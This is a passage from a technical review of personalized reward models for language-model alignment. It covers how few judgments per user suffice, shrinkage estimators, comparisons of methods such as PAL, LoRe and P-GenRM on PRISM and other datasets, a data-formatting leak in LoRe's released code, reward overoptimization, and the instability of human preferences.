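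Barreto and colleagues tested more directly what happens when a model learns its features without knowing who made each judgment. They trained an ordinary population reward, froze its last layer of 1,024 features, and fitted a separate set of weights on those features for each user. After ten judgments per user, these personalized rewards were no better than the population reward, while the authors' own 32 features reached about 70%. They conclude that the ordinary features do not capture how people differ. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because ten judgments are far too few to fit 1,024 weights even if the features are right.

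### When users fall into a few types

If there are only a few types of user, a developer has to learn each user's type instead of a continuous taste. Hahn and Moon showed in 2010 that this makes the incidental parameter problem much less severe, because the chance of assigning a user to the wrong type shrinks exponentially as T, the number of judgments per user, grows. The probability of assigning everyone correctly therefore tends to 1 even if N, the number of users, grows as fast as some exponential function of T. The bias of ordinary fixed effects shrinks far more slowly, in proportion to 1/T.

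T still has to be large enough to tell the types apart. Suppose the taste for length is 1 for half the users and −1 for the other half, and each user judges T pairs of equally good responses. The developer assigns each user to the type that best fits their choices, then estimates the two tastes from the resulting groups. As N grows, the results converge to the values in this table.

| True tastes | Judgments (T) | Users assigned to the wrong type | Estimated tastes |
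|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 5 | 12% | 1.18 and −1.18 |
| 1 and −1 | 21 | 1.1% | 1.005 and −1.005 |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 5 | 36% | 0.83 and −0.83 |

The estimates are too extreme because the developer sorts users by the same choices that determine the estimates. A user with a taste of −1 who happens to pick the longer response four times out of five joins the wrong group and makes its estimated preference for length higher than its true preference.

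The developer can avoid this bias by averaging over the types instead of assigning each user to one, as in a random-effects analysis. With pairs of equal quality and two types, this requires at least three judgments per user, because there are three unknowns: the two tastes and the share of users with each.

Averaging doesn't help if users don't fall into distinct types. If tastes are normally distributed with a variance of 0.5, as in the previous section, the best two types have tastes 0.56 above and below the average. Even when every user is assigned to the right type, the typical error is 0.43. By the simple shrinkage formula, a continuous estimate reaches the same accuracy after about 14 judgments and keeps improving with more.

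PAL performed very well in a test with two clear types of user. The posts and summaries came from Reddit, but the labels depended only on length, with a majority preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. With two prototypes, accuracy was 91.6% for new users who gave ten judgments each, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested PAL on simulated users with more varied tastes, responses chosen with its rewards beat the original model's responses only 56% of the time after five judgments and 61% after twenty. Their own method reached 77% and 85%. They gave both methods the same number of tuning experiments, but the comparison deserves some caution because they developed one of the methods.

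Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on human choices between generated images. It beat the best earlier reward model by about 2.5 percentage points, but they note that it could do so even with a single prototype, and therefore without any personalization. They suspect that the strict instructions given to the people who judged the images made their choices too uniform.

### What the theorems prove

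Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a given model's training loss and its population loss. The bound depends on the number of raters, N, and the number of judgments from each. If each rater gives more judgments but N stays fixed, the bound approaches a constant above zero, because the sample of raters may not be representative. If N grows, the bound approaches zero at a rate of 1/√N, even with one judgment per rater.

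This last result is consistent with the incidental parameter problem because each person's total number of judgments grows without limit. Barreto and colleagues draw raters with replacement from a fixed population, and they attribute the result to the same people being drawn repeatedly.

Their second bound covers the model that training selects, and it also depends on how flexible the class of models is. Their general limit on the logarithm of this flexibility is proportional to the number of people in the population. If each added rater is new to the system, this limit grows as fast as the data, so a bound calculated with it does not shrink.

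They also describe a way around this, which is to treat the fitting of a user's weights as part of the model, so that only the features remain to be learned. The features are then evaluated instead by how well they predict a user's choices once the system has fitted the weights to a few judgments. More users do help with that, even if T is fixed. But the features that predict best are not necessarily the true ones, because the weights used with them are noisy.

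Chen and colleagues prove a result for PAL with a linear measure of distance and randomly drawn responses. Let D be the number of dimensions in the original representation of a response. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected loss for a new user exceeds the best possible by at most

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/T),

where the new user and the N existing users all give T judgments. The first term is the cost of learning the shared part, and it disappears as N grows. The second is the cost of learning the user's own weights, and it does not depend on N. The practical message is that the number of judgments a newcomer needs grows with K. For existing users, an earlier analysis without prototypes had given a number that grows with D, which can be in the thousands.

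The theorem does not establish whether a handful of judgments is enough. The loss is at most 1, but with K = 8 and T = 5 the second term of the upper bound is already 1.26, so the bound is uninformative in that case. The theorem also bounds only prediction loss, so it does not show how accurate the features or weights are.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) has the strongest-sounding result. In its setup, a system is repeatedly given a randomly drawn user, shows them a set of responses, records their choice, and refits the features and all the weights. Kang measures regret, which is the reward a user loses when the system recommends its top-ranked response instead of the one that is best for them. Under certain conditions, the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit even if the process runs forever.

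The main condition is that users are diverse enough for their weights to vary in every direction of feature space that could change which response is best. If no user cared about bullet points, for instance, their choices would contain no information about how to measure that feature. Kang proves that this diversity is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, the total regret of any method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true rewards and that each user's best response beats the second best by some minimum amount.

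Kang states that all the main theorems assume a finite set of users. As the number of rounds grows, so does the number of judgments from each user, so the theorem does not cover the case where N grows and T is fixed. In simulations with ten users and ten features, the last recommendation with any regret came after about 103,000 rounds in the quickest of three runs and after 380,000 in the slowest, or about 10,000 to 38,000 judgments per user.

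### Learning where to start

Cai and colleagues' method, meta reward modeling, trains the features much as Barreto and colleagues describe. It also learns a common starting point w₀ for every user's weights. To adapt to a user, the system takes one gradient step from w₀ toward weights that better fit the user's judgments. During training, it adapts to each user with 10% of their judgments, tests the result on the other 90%, and adjusts w₀ and the features to improve the test results.

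Stopping after one step is a form of shrinkage toward w₀, which serves as the population average. The system learns w₀ from other users, which is an advantage over a penalty that pulls toward zero. The strength of the pull depends largely on the step size the developers set, not on an estimate of how much tastes vary.

Testing on separate judgments also removes one cause of bias in shared parameters, which is that the same judgments determine both a user's weights and the features. But the features still adapt to the noise in the weights. In the running example, suppose tastes of 2 and −2 are equally common and the true value of b is 1. If the system has no judgments from a user, the value of b that best predicts their choices is about 0.42 when quality differences are small. That value would be wrong for a user whose taste is well known.

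The measured gains are small. On PRISM, the method predicted 64.9% of new users' choices correctly, compared with 64.2% for a population reward. On Reddit summaries, with 50 judgments from each new user and 100 from each training user, the figures were 69.0% and 67.8%. Cai and colleagues also report slightly higher numbers for a version built on a newer base model, but they do not report results for a population reward trained on that base, so those numbers are weaker evidence about the effect of personalization.

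A more informative test is an ablation on PRISM, in which Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights independently, without the learned starting point. Accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of the population reward, which isn't personalized. So in this test, shared features improved on the population reward only when users' weights were shrunk toward the learned starting point, and the gain was small. Using more than two features made no noticeable difference.

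Cai and colleagues also tried to help the users whom the model predicts worst by giving more weight in training to those with the highest losses. For the worst-predicted 10% of new users, this raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because many PRISM participants have only a few test judgments, so some of them end up in the bottom tenth by chance.

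Variational methods learn to shrink user estimates in another way. In variational preference learning (Poddar et al., 2024), a neural network maps a user's judgments to a probability distribution over a list of numbers that describe the user. Training penalizes distributions that differ from a common starting distribution, so the distribution for a user with little data stays close to it. This resembles a random-effects analysis, but the network only approximates the correct distribution for each user, and approximation errors can still bias the shared part of the model.

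In the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues, responses chosen with the variational method beat the original model's responses 78% of the time after five judgments, about the same as the 77% for reward factorization. After twenty judgments, the variational method reached only 80%, compared with 85% for reward factorization. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the variational method's network has difficulty using many examples. Good shrinkage should weaken as judgments accumulate, but the network did not seem to have learned to weaken it in this test. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 64.0% for the variational method with new users, no better than the population reward.

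## Do a few judgments improve predictions for real people?

Reported gains from personalizing rewards vary widely. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues' method beat a population reward by 0.7 percentage points, while Bose and colleagues reported a 10-point gain for LoRe. A gain can come from learning the user's preferences, but also from a weak baseline or an error in the data.

### What a fair test needs

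A fair test uses real people's choices that were not in the training data. Simulated users often choose without noise, and their tastes may have exactly the form that the model assumes. The test should also hold out whole turns (a prompt and all its responses) rather than single pairs. If the training data shows that a user prefers A to B and B to C, a model can predict the choice between A and C without learning anything about the user's taste.

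A personalized reward model should be compared with a population reward trained on the same people's judgments. In an experiment by Eldagla and colleagues on the Community Alignment dataset, a pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and a personalized model trained on the dataset predicted about 67%. The personal weights contributed nothing to this gain, which came from learning what the annotators had in common.

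The swap test checks whether a model's user-specific parameters contain information about the user. The model predicts each user's choices twice, once with that user's parameters and once with a randomly chosen other user's. If both sets of predictions are equally accurate, the parameters have not captured anything useful about individuals.

Passing the swap test is not enough. Suppose the two responses in each pair are equally good, half of users pick the longer one 80% of the time, and the other half pick it 40% of the time. A population reward always predicts the longer response and is right 60% of the time. A simple personalized model predicts the longer or shorter response, depending on which the user has chosen more often so far.

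| Basis for the prediction | 1 judgment | 5 judgments | Unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own judgments | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Another user's judgments | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| The population reward | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With one judgment, predictions based on the user's own data beat those based on another user's by 8 points, so the judgment contains information about the user's taste. But the personalized model is no better than the population reward. The gap in the swap test is also larger than the benefit of personalization at five judgments, because using another user's parameters makes predictions worse than using none.

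### No gain from personal weights

Eldagla and colleagues applied both comparisons to real users. Like LoRe, their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, learns its features from the 4,096 numbers a pretrained reward model produces for each response. User u's weights are the sum of a shared part, w̄, and a personal deviation, δ_u. The method fits the features, w̄ and all the deviations together. Separate penalties limit the shared and personal parts of the reward. Because these penalties apply to the reward itself, rescaling the features does not weaken them the way it does in reward factorization.

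The main experiment used 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each. After fitting, the researchers set every δ_u to zero, which left a single reward for everyone. This changed accuracy by an average of only 0.07 percentage points (standard deviation 0.19) across different numbers of features and random seeds. In the swap test, users' own parameters did about as well as another user's, both here and in the PRISM experiment, which included 1,029 participants.

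The researchers also tested the model on new users. They learned the features and w̄ from 140 people, then kept both fixed and fitted only δ_u for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from the new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

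The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs. The loss at five pairs is no larger than this variation, so it is only weak evidence that personalization did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. Five pairs is very little data here, since they may come from as few as two choices among four responses. If the loss is real, the penalty was probably too weak for users with so little data.

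Personal weights gave no gain even for users with more data, whether the 141 with at least 200 pairs (about 67 choices) or the 37 with at least 250. The penalty does not seem to have hidden a real effect, since the contribution of the personal weights stayed within noise at every penalty strength tried, including zero.

The shared part of the reward was much more reliable. When the researchers fitted it separately to two halves of a larger group of 941 users, the reward from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own reward (67.0% and 67.2%). Yet the two weight vectors pointed in different directions, with a cosine of only 0.37. A shared reward can therefore predict well even when the data do not determine its weights precisely.

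### Planted tastes

A method may find no individual differences because it cannot detect them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known tastes, who all judged responses from the same pool. For 37% of the pairs, at least two users made opposite choices. A single reward for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while personal rewards predicted 91%. In the swap test, a user's own parameters were on average 40 points more accurate than another user's.

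Another check used real responses from PRISM, each represented by 4,096 numbers. The researchers divided the users into two groups, gave them opposite tastes along one direction in that space, and changed the representations so that users' choices reflected these tastes. With 15 pairs per user, personal rewards reached 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a common reward. Without the planted tastes, personal rewards were less accurate than the common one, at 54% against 57%.

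So 15 pairs are enough to detect some individual differences, but the planted difference was very large, half as long as the typical difference between two responses. If ordinary differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a single direction would account for only about 1/64 of their length, so the planted signal would be about 32 times stronger than an ordinary one. The problem was also easy because there were only two groups, with exactly opposite tastes.

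Eldagla and colleagues accept that their null result does not rule out weaker tastes, or tastes the model represents differently. They used only one pretrained model, and their method gives each user one set of weights for all prompts. Someone who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to philosophical questions might therefore look indifferent to length. The planted tastes did not test this, because they were the same for every prompt and lay in a direction the model could represent.

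### The error in LoRe's data

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the code that Bose and colleagues released for LoRe. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected response as a list. The language model therefore received every rejected response with brackets and quotation marks around it, and a reward model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone.

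The held-out data had the same formatting error, so testing on unseen choices did not expose it. With the error, LoRe's held-out accuracy was about 98%. When the researchers formatted both responses the same way, it fell to about 59%, roughly the accuracy of the pretrained model. Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected their published accuracies. Their reported 10-point gain on PRISM is therefore not reliable evidence that a few judgments help.

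A swap test could have revealed this leak, because the brackets identified the rejected response no matter who was choosing, so another user's parameters would have worked just as well. However, the swap test cannot detect every leak. If the training data contain a user's choices between A and B and between B and C, that user's parameters may encode the answer for A and C, while a stranger's will not. The personalized model would then pass the swap test because of the leak, which is why holding out whole turns also matters.

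On corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the pretrained model, while Reward Basis Decomposition scored 3.0 points above it. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of held-out choices. It nearly matched the pretrained model when it used a single feature, so the extra features seem to have mainly helped it memorize. LoRe limits users' weights, but this does not stop the shared features from fitting noise.

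### Large gains for simulated users

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found large gains, but mainly for simulated users. In one dataset, P-SOUPS, the designers gave users opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so the users disagreed on nearly every pair of responses. In another, Personal-LLM, the users were eight existing reward models. Only the third contained human choices, made by the five annotators who had judged the most pairs of Reddit summaries.

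The baseline was a reward model trained on everyone's pooled judgments. Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS, where accuracy varied by as much as 36% between methods. On the human judgments, nearly all the methods performed about as well as the baseline. One likely reason is that the five annotators mostly agreed. Each one's choices matched the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time, whereas one simulated user in Personal-LLM matched it only 33% of the time.

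These experiments do not show whether a few judgments improve predictions for real people, because the five annotators were the most prolific in their dataset and the new users in the adaptation test were simulated and gave 30, 100 or 300 judgments each. In that test, a method trained to adapt to new users was nearly as accurate as reward models trained on each user's full data. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than using the population reward.

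Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalization makes a reward model worse at what it could already do. They started with a model trained to recognize safe responses and sound reasoning, then trained it further on individual users' preferences. On a standard test of reward models, its accuracy in safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on the simulated users but hardly changed after training on the human judgments. Some of the loss may come from further training on narrow data rather than from personalization, since the comparison was with the model before this training. Even so, measuring only accuracy on users' choices can miss a loss of accuracy on questions where users should not differ.

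### Three examples from real users

The best evidence that very few judgments can help comes from *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). P-GenRM gives a language model a few of the user's earlier choices instead of fitting weights. The model writes a description of the user's tastes and a list of scoring criteria for the current prompt, then scores the responses. The criteria can change with the prompt. For one PRISM participant, the model emphasized specific recommendations when the topic was music and added openness to several viewpoints when the topic was moral responsibility.

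The tests used PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark with 131 real users of Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and 720 PRISM participants. The table shows the accuracy of several methods built on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Earlier choices used to personalize? | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, without training | No | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| PAL | Yes | 57.3% | 56.7% |
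| Variational preference learning | Yes | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Population reward | No | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | Yes, three | 72.7% | 65.3% |

The population reward uses no information about individual users, but it easily beats PAL and variational preference learning, which do. PAL would look successful if it were compared only with the untrained judge. Switching to a 70-billion-parameter language model raises the population reward's accuracy on Chatbot Arena to 71.1%, still without any user information. A model can therefore score high on a benchmark for personalized rewards without personalizing anything.

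P-GenRM beats the population reward by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Each method's standard error is about 2 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 on PRISM, so neither gain is precisely measured. The benchmark includes only users whom a filter selected as suitable for personalization, so gains for ordinary users may be smaller.

P-GenRM also differs from the population reward in ways that are unrelated to the user. It reasons in text before scoring, and it first learned to do so from examples that a stronger model had written. One comparison, which comes close to a swap test, helps separate the effect of the user's history from these differences. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users, accuracy was 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. With eight scores based on the user's own history, it was 73.6% and 65.8%. The model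 therefore uses information about the individual. But on PRISM the gap of 8.1 points is much larger than the 2.5-point advantage over the population reward, because scoring with other people's histories was less accurate than scoring with no history.

The own-history results may also reflect more than users' lasting preferences. The paper defines a user's history as the earlier turns of a dialogue. If some examples come from the conversation the model is judging, they may be better evidence of what the user wants in that conversation than of what the user will want next week.

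On Chatbot Arena, accuracy depended strongly on the number of examples.

| Examples from the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

With one or two examples, P-GenRM did worse than the population reward's 67.2%. Its performance jumped with three, which is surprising because each judgment should usually add less than the one before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain that three choices are the minimum for seeing a consistent pattern, but two of three choices will often agree by chance. They adopted three examples as their standard setting, so it would be worth repeating the experiment on other users before treating three as a threshold.

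P-GenRM improved further when it averaged several scores. The best version combined 16 scores based on the user's own history with scores from eight similar users, and reached 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Most of this gain came from averaging out randomness in the model's output, since 32 scores from the user's history alone reached 75.6% and 67.7%. Adding similar users resembles shrinkage toward a group, but the formula weights the user's average and the group's average equally, however many judgments the user has given. Empirical Bayes would rely less on the group as the user's data grew.

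### Choosing between models for each user

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) reports a larger benefit from knowing the user. The study estimates users' preferences and uses them to evaluate a router, a system that chooses among responses from different language models. The baseline always shows the response of the model with the highest average utility across users. A router given only the prompt has a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline. Adding the user's preferences raises the predicted win rate to 65%, so they account for 11 of the 15 points above 50%.

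The baseline is sensible, and comparing against the router that knows only the prompt isolates the value of user information. But a predicted win rate is weaker evidence than a count of new choices. Suppose no user prefers longer or shorter responses, and a developer uses Firth's penalty to estimate each user's length preference from five choices between responses of equal quality. If the developer then shows each user the length they seem to prefer, the same estimates predict that users will choose it over the other length 66% of the time on average, when the true rate is 50%. Using separate judgments to choose the responses and to evaluate them would prevent this inflation. The example doesn't show that the router's gain is an artifact, but it shows why the size of the gain depends on how the evaluation treats errors in the estimated preferences.

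Zervas also found that describing a user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as personalized routing, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. A developer who already knows what a user wants may therefore not need a separate reward model to act on it. This doesn't show how well the router would work for someone who has given only five judgments, because its benefit depends on how accurately the system estimates that person's preferences.

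### Why do the results conflict?

Leakage explains much of LoRe's apparent success, but there is no evidence of a similar error in the other studies. The remaining conflict is between Eldagla and colleagues' null result and P-GenRM's modest gains on real users.

Too few judgments can explain why P-GenRM failed with one or two examples and why new users in Community Alignment gained nothing from five pairs, but it is a poor explanation for the null result among users with more than 200 pairs. In other settings, a few real choices have been enough to improve predictions. Bai and colleagues' personal weights improved predictions about images for people with only 11 to 20 training pairs, and Revelt and Train predicted households' choices of electricity supplier much better after 7 to 11 earlier choices. Both studies compared personal predictions with those of a population model.

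Individual differences may be weaker in judgments of text. A rough calculation suggests that even perfect knowledge of a user could add little. Suppose the part of the reward difference that everyone shares is normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 1, and the personal part is independent of it with a standard deviation of 1/3. The user's reward then ranks 10% of pairs differently from the population reward, but it predicts 68% of the user's choices, compared with 67% for the population reward. The gain is small because the user is nearly indifferent on most of the pairs whose ranking changes, so their choices on those pairs are close to random. With a personal standard deviation of 1/2, the gain is still about 2 percentage points.

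The population accuracy in this calculation is close to what the shared weights achieved on Community Alignment. Real differences between people could therefore be hard to detect from accuracy, especially once errors in the estimated weights reduce the gain. This would also fit the small improvement that Cai and colleagues measured on PRISM, and the finding that PEBS predicted PRISM ratings better without ranking more pairs correctly.

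Dong and colleagues propose measuring the "room for personalization" as the gap between a population reward's accuracy and the consistency of users' own choices. They suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 90%, but none of their datasets includes repeated judgments. Even repeated judgments would give only a range for the best possible accuracy. If a person makes the same choice again 75% of the time, someone who knew that person's choice probabilities exactly could predict between 75% and 85% of the choices. The figure is 75% if the person is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and 85% if they are equally uncertain about every pair. A population reward with 67% accuracy would then leave substantial room for personalization. If people repeated only 56% of their choices, the range would be 56% to 67%, which would leave no room.

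Unsuitable features could produce the same null result even if tastes differ a lot. Eldagla and colleagues used representations from a model trained to predict common preferences, so they may omit what people disagree about. P-GenRM takes the responses themselves as input and can apply different criteria to different prompts, which might explain why it benefited somewhat from PRISM data when personal weights did not. But the two studies also used different users, since PersonalRewardBench selected people who seemed suitable for personalization.

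Some evidence from outside AI feedback suggests that the form of the data matters. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues compared two ways of recommending products and books. One gave a language model a user's past reviews and descriptions of the items. The other learned only from records of which users interacted with which items, and needed about a million interactions across all users to do as well. Cruz and colleagues point out that a review can describe characteristics shared by many items, while an interaction records only one choice. In PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.2% when it received the participant's account of how an AI should respond. These results suggest that asking users what they want may sometimes be more useful than collecting a few more choices.

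Testing P-GenRM and personal weights on the same unfiltered users would help show whether the differences between users are weak or the features are unsuitable. If neither method beat a population reward trained on the same judgments, weak differences would be the more likely explanation. If only P-GenRM beat it, and lost its advantage when given randomly chosen users' histories, the problem would more likely be the features or the use of the same weights for every prompt.

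## When is a personalized reward reliable enough to act on?

Five judgments can be enough for some uses of a personalized reward but far too few for others. A system might use the reward to choose between two existing responses, to search for or train toward the highest-scoring response, or to support a statement about what the user values. In the earlier example, tastes for length have mean zero and variance 0.5, and each user makes five choices between equally good responses. The best estimate of a user's taste is then about 38% of the taste those choices suggest.

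Choosing between two responses is the least demanding use of a personalized reward. If the responses are equally good and differ only in length, the system only has to determine whether the user prefers longer or shorter ones. By the normal approximation, it gets this right for 71% of users. Most of the mistakes affect users who hardly care about length, so the system still achieves 62% of the reward gain that perfect knowledge of users' tastes would provide.

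Describing a user's preferences requires more evidence. For a user who picks the longer response all five times, the 95% interval for a_u runs from about −0.3 to 2.0, and there is an 8% chance that the user prefers shorter responses. With b = 1, this user might give up two units of quality for a longer response, or none. The data suggest that the user probably prefers longer responses, but not how strongly.

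### Searching for the highest reward selects errors

Optimization is riskier because it favors responses with high estimated rewards, and an estimate can be high partly because of error. If the unshrunk estimate of a response's personal gain is 1.0, the true gain is 0.38 on average. If the response also scores 0.6 lower than the alternative on the part of the reward that all users share, it appears 0.4 better overall but is 0.22 worse on average.

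The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. In the table, the personal part of each response's reward has variance 0.5 and the errors have variance 0.8. Both are independent across responses, and the system picks the response with the highest unshrunk estimate.

| Candidates | Estimated personal reward of the winner | True average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
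| 4 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.01 | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.86 | 1.10 | 1.76 |

Searching still raises the true reward, so it has some use when nothing else is at stake. It does harm when the system gives up quality for an overstated personal gain.

Training a language model on the reward always involves such an exchange. Let s be the amount by which training increases the length of responses, and let s²/2 be the cost of moving that far from the original model. The user's net gain is a_u s − s²/2, which is highest at s = a_u. Training on the unshrunk estimate â_u sets s = â_u. Since a_u averages 0.38 â_u for users with that estimate, their average net gain is

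0.38 â_u² − 0.50 â_u² = −0.12 â_u².

Averaged over all users, this is a loss of 0.15, so the developer would have done better not to personalize. Training on the shrunk estimate gives a gain of 0.10, compared with 0.25 with perfect knowledge. The unshrunk estimate breaks even at eight judgments, where the shrinkage weight reaches one half. Stronger training, by halving the penalty, doubles both s and the loss.

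Shrinkage works here because, if the population distribution is right, the shrunk estimate equals the average true reward given the user's judgments. This holds for every response, including the one the system picks. It may not hold if the distribution is wrong or the features omit something important, and searching more responses is then more likely to turn up the ones the model gets most wrong. Cai and colleagues warn that limited, narrow feedback can make exploitation of such errors worse for personalized rewards than for ordinary ones.

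### Accurate rewards can still guide generation badly

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rewards that predict choices well also lead to better responses. It uses reward-guided decoding, which builds a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the language model's most probable next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward to each one's log-probability, and keeps the token with the highest total.

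They first checked how often this combined score ranks a user's chosen response above the rejected one, which they call policy accuracy. On Reddit summaries, LoRe predicted 83% of choices as a reward model and had a policy accuracy of 81%. Another method, which uses a small separate network for each user, predicted 77% of choices, but its policy accuracy was only 50% to 55%. The language model without any reward scored 62% to 65%. Across methods, the rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each correlation used fewer than a dozen methods, so the exact values are uncertain.

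A better test compares the generated text with something the user wrote. Rezk and colleagues built a dataset, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and titles. In each pair of titles, the preferred one is the author's own and the rejected one belongs to a similar paper. The table shows how well each reward predicted the preferred title, and how closely the titles generated with it matched the words of the real ones (ROUGE-1, out of 100). The language model that generated the titles had 7 billion parameters.

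| Guidance | Reward accuracy | Overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5 |
| Population reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Reward factorization | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Similar examples from the user, in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of almost 20 points in reward accuracy made no difference to the titles. Putting a few of the user's earlier examples in the prompt worked best, although with a 0.5-billion-parameter model it did slightly worse than no guidance. When Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to judge the titles it had guided, the population reward scored its titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, even though the overlap had risen by only half a point. A developer who evaluates responses with the same reward that produced them will therefore tend to see an improvement even when users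 would not.

Too few judgments per user can't be the whole explanation, because the population reward shows the same gap between prediction and generation. The decoding method is probably part of the problem, because it needs scores for unfinished text and most reward models are trained on complete responses. Choosing among complete responses avoids this problem, but can still favor responses that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since an author might like a title they would not have written. The results are a good reason to test generated responses directly, but they don't show that accurate personal rewards are useless in general.

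### Judgments that change from day to day

More judgments reduce the error only if they measure something stable. Suppose a user's taste for length differs between sittings, with variance ω² around a long-run average. If the user gives T judgments spread evenly over S sittings, the variance of the estimate is roughly

ω²/S + 4/T.

With ω² = 0.25, a million judgments in one sitting measure that day's taste very precisely but still leave a variance of 0.25. Twenty judgments over ten sittings leave 0.225. The earlier shrinkage formula, which ignores ω², would give the million judgments almost full weight.

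In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such instability in existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, 17% of ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

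They then classified 44 PRISM cases in which ratings of identical text differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to cases already selected for inconsistency, and the classification relied on judging whether the content gave people anything to prefer. The ratings may also exaggerate how unstable choices are, since someone can rate everything 20 points higher on a good day and still rank two responses the same way.

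Some inconsistency in a user's judgments is harmless. A person who picks one response over another 75% of the time has a weak preference, and the Bradley–Terry model represents it correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that the model doesn't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to surface wording.

Repeated questions can measure how much a user's preference varies between sittings. A developer could show some pairs twice in one sitting and others again a week later, with the order of the responses switched. If users repeat their choice 70% of the time within a sitting but 62% of the time a week later, the variance in choice probability between sittings is half of the eight-point drop, or 0.04. This means the same user's probability of picking the longer response varies with a standard deviation of 0.20. People may remember their first answer,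 so within a sitting it is safer to use pairs with different text but the same difference in length.

Adding users gives a more precise estimate of how often people make the same choice when shown a pair again. With 1,000 users and one repeated pair each, the standard error of this rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. Identifying which users are unstable is much harder, because someone who chooses at random will still repeat all their choices on three pairs 12.5% of the time. Repeating pairs also can't reveal a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable.

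### Start from the population reward

A personal estimate may be noisy, unstable or based on the wrong features, so a sensible default is to use the population reward and adjust it for a user only where evidence supports the change. Improving the default can also help more than personalizing it. When Chen and colleagues predicted held-out PRISM choices, adding personal information gained at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a stronger pooled model gained 1.11. On the full PRISM test set, Rezk and colleagues measured 64.5% accuracy for the population reward and 62.7% for the best personalized one.

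Evidence that a personalized reward is more accurate than the population reward has to come from judgments not used in fitting. But a developer can't run this test separately for each user, because each user gives too few judgments. Suppose the two rewards disagree on 10% of pairs, and the personalized one is right about 60% of those. Using it then raises accuracy by two percentage points. To detect that gain with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 190 pairs on which the rewards disagree, which means collecting about 1,900 held-out judgments.

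The developer can instead pool users who have given similar numbers of judgments and find the number at which adaptation starts to help on average. This threshold would be unnecessary if the population distribution were exactly right, because shrinkage already keeps the adjustment small when a user has given few judgments. It protects against errors from a wrong distribution or poor features.

A test that fails to detect differences between users does not show that they are alike. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that inconclusive human evaluations of language models often reflect too little data rather than equal quality. A developer who falls back on the population reward after an inconclusive test is choosing which error to risk, and should record that choice.

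Even if a reward passes this test, the responses it produces still need testing. Users could choose, without knowing which is which, between a response based on the population reward and one based on their own. Adding a third response based on another user's reward would extend the swap test to generation. If the deployed system will search 100 candidates per prompt, the test should too, because errors that are harmless with two candidates may matter with more.

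### Report an interval and ask what matters

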